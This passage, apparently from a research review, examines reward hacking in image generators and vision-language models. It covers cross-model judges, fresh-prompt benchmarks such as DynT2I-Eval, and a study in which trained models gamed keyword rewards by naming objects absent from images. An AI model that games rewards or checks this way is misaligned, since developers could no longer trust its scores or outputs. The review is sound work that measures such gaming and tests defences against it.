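The main score was Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the critic's family, answering the questions. InternVL3.5-38B, from a different family, then answered the same questions. The table shows scores before and after training. The two Soft-TIFA columns cover 400 GenEval 2 prompts that weren't in the training set.

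| Generator | Soft-TIFA, Qwen3-VL-8B | Soft-TIFA, InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval (detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

The two judges' scores differ by about 16 points on the untrained generators but show similar gains, and the detector shows smaller gains in the same direction, so errors that only Qwen makes can't explain most of the improvement. When Li and colleagues used InternVL as the critic and Qwen as the judge, Stable Diffusion's score rose only from 19.6 to 25.4. The larger gain from Qwen's critiques also appeared in InternVL's scores, so a weakness in InternVL as a critic is a more likely explanation than a bias in Qwen toward its own family.

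None of this shows that the two models make independent errors, because a mistake they share would raise both scores. In earlier work, Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests suggested that models' accidental errors mostly differ, while *GenOlympiad* suggested that models share mistakes.

A developer who requires both judges to accept gets fewer false acceptances only if the judges make different errors. If each judge wrongly accepts 35 percent of failed requirements, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *UniGenBench++*, the pair would accept 12 percent if their errors were independent, but still 35 percent if they always made the same errors. Requiring both to accept can also increase false rejections. If each judge rejects 10 percent of satisfied requirements, the pair would reject 19 percent if their errors were independent.

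Even two independent judges can fail to detect changes that the questions don't cover. In another experiment, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene as a vintage film photograph. When they trained FLUX.2-klein with a simpler method that doesn't cancel the critic's additions, its Soft-TIFA score rose from 23.5 to 28.5, but the share of its images that looked like faded film rose from 4 to 94 percent. Training with Hindsight Twins kept that share at 3 percent but raised the score only to 24.4, so the generator that had taken on the film look scored higher.

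A film look doesn't contradict most prompts, so this isn't necessarily gaming. But it does show the limit of checking with a second model. InternVL detected the change because the researchers asked it a new question, whether the image looked like a vintage photograph. The original questions alone would not have prompted it to report the change.

The study also provides some of the best evidence that generators mainly learn consistent errors. When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the critiques with critiques of other images, the simpler method's score on Stable Diffusion fell only from 30.2 to 29.7. When the critic instead added sunset light to every scene, the score dropped to 16.0, below the untrained generator's 19.6, and nearly every image had a sunset.

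### Fresh prompts

New questions can also come from new prompts. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subjects, settings and logical requirements. Software recombines the parts, and a language model turns each combination into a prompt with its own checklist. About a trillion combinations are possible, so a developer can't prepare a generator for the specific prompts in the next test.

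To measure the benefit, they made four sets of 500 prompts and used only the first to tune the generators' settings. Of 26 settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the one with the best VQAScore on the first set ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the other three. It kept at most 14 percent of its gain over the default settings, and on one set it did worse than the default. For FLUX.2-klein-4B, the chosen settings ranked between third and sixth out of 24 on the other sets, but kept almost none of their gain over the default.

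Fresh prompts can thus expose a gain that depends on a particular set of prompts, including a gain due to luck, but they are much less effective against a trick that works on any prompt. The experiment used VQAScore to grade both the old and the new sets, so a generator that had learned to exploit VQAScore on any prompt would have kept its advantage. The experiment also did not change the generators' weights, so no generator could learn such a trick during it.

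Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove bias from imperfect graders. Their faithfulness judge, based on Qwen3.5, compares each pair of images twice, with the order reversed the second time. In a sample of 150 comparisons, it gave exactly the same verdict as people 84.7 percent of the time.

### When an extra check makes gaming worse

Each check added to a reward is also something new to exploit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images in text. The models were supposed to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer, in a way that favored refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The most detailed one also rewarded visual evidence and penalized invented details, again using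 keywords.

Qwen3-VL-235B then judged which answers gamed the reward. The rows give the size of the model under training, not of the grader.

| Trained model | Form only | Form and answer keywords | With visual evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

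Checking the answer greatly reduced gaming, but checking the evidence increased it again by 2 to 3 points at all four sizes. A model can pass a keyword check by naming likely objects, whether or not they are in the picture. The increases are small and depend on another model's judgments, so their consistency across sizes is stronger evidence than any single increase.

In a separate task with questions about charts, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead of keywords, and gaming fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the task changed along with the checker. The same vision-language model also supplied part of the reward and judged the outcome, so it would have missed any gaming that exploited its own errors.

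The researchers looked for gaming among the answers that earned more reward than the model's answers had before reinforcement learning. In several runs, gaming was more common among these than among all answers. Developers of image generators could similarly have people inspect the images whose scores rose most during training, which should reveal exploits faster than inspecting a random sample.

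### What the designs need and how researchers tested them

The table compares the designs with reported tests. "Optimized" means that training raised the score of that very grader.

| Design | Main requirements | Optimized? | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Preference data, up to 26 billion parameters | Yes | People judged faithfulness |
| Pixel checker | Prompts about simple shapes, human judgments to set thresholds | Yes | People's preferences, automatic benchmarks |
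| Second judge | Another large model to answer every question | No, evaluation only | Object detector |
| Fresh prompts | New prompts and images for each test | No, only settings tuned | Same graders on new prompts |
| Keyword check of visual evidence | Keyword rules | Yes, for text answers | A larger vision-language model |

The two designs with the strongest tests have opposite weaknesses. A large reward model can judge almost any prompt, but it needs many human choices for training and a lot of computing power at every step. The pixel checker needs little of either once its thresholds are set, but it can't tell a cat from a dog. This restriction is less severe than it seems, because the generator trained on shapes also produced better counts and positions on ordinary prompts.

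Both studies show training runs that improved the images, but this doesn't show that the grader would withstand an attempt to break it. A harder test would keep training with a weaker KL penalty, collect the highest-scoring images at several points, and have people check each one against its prompt. If their faithfulness held steady while the score kept rising, the evidence for resistance would be much stronger.
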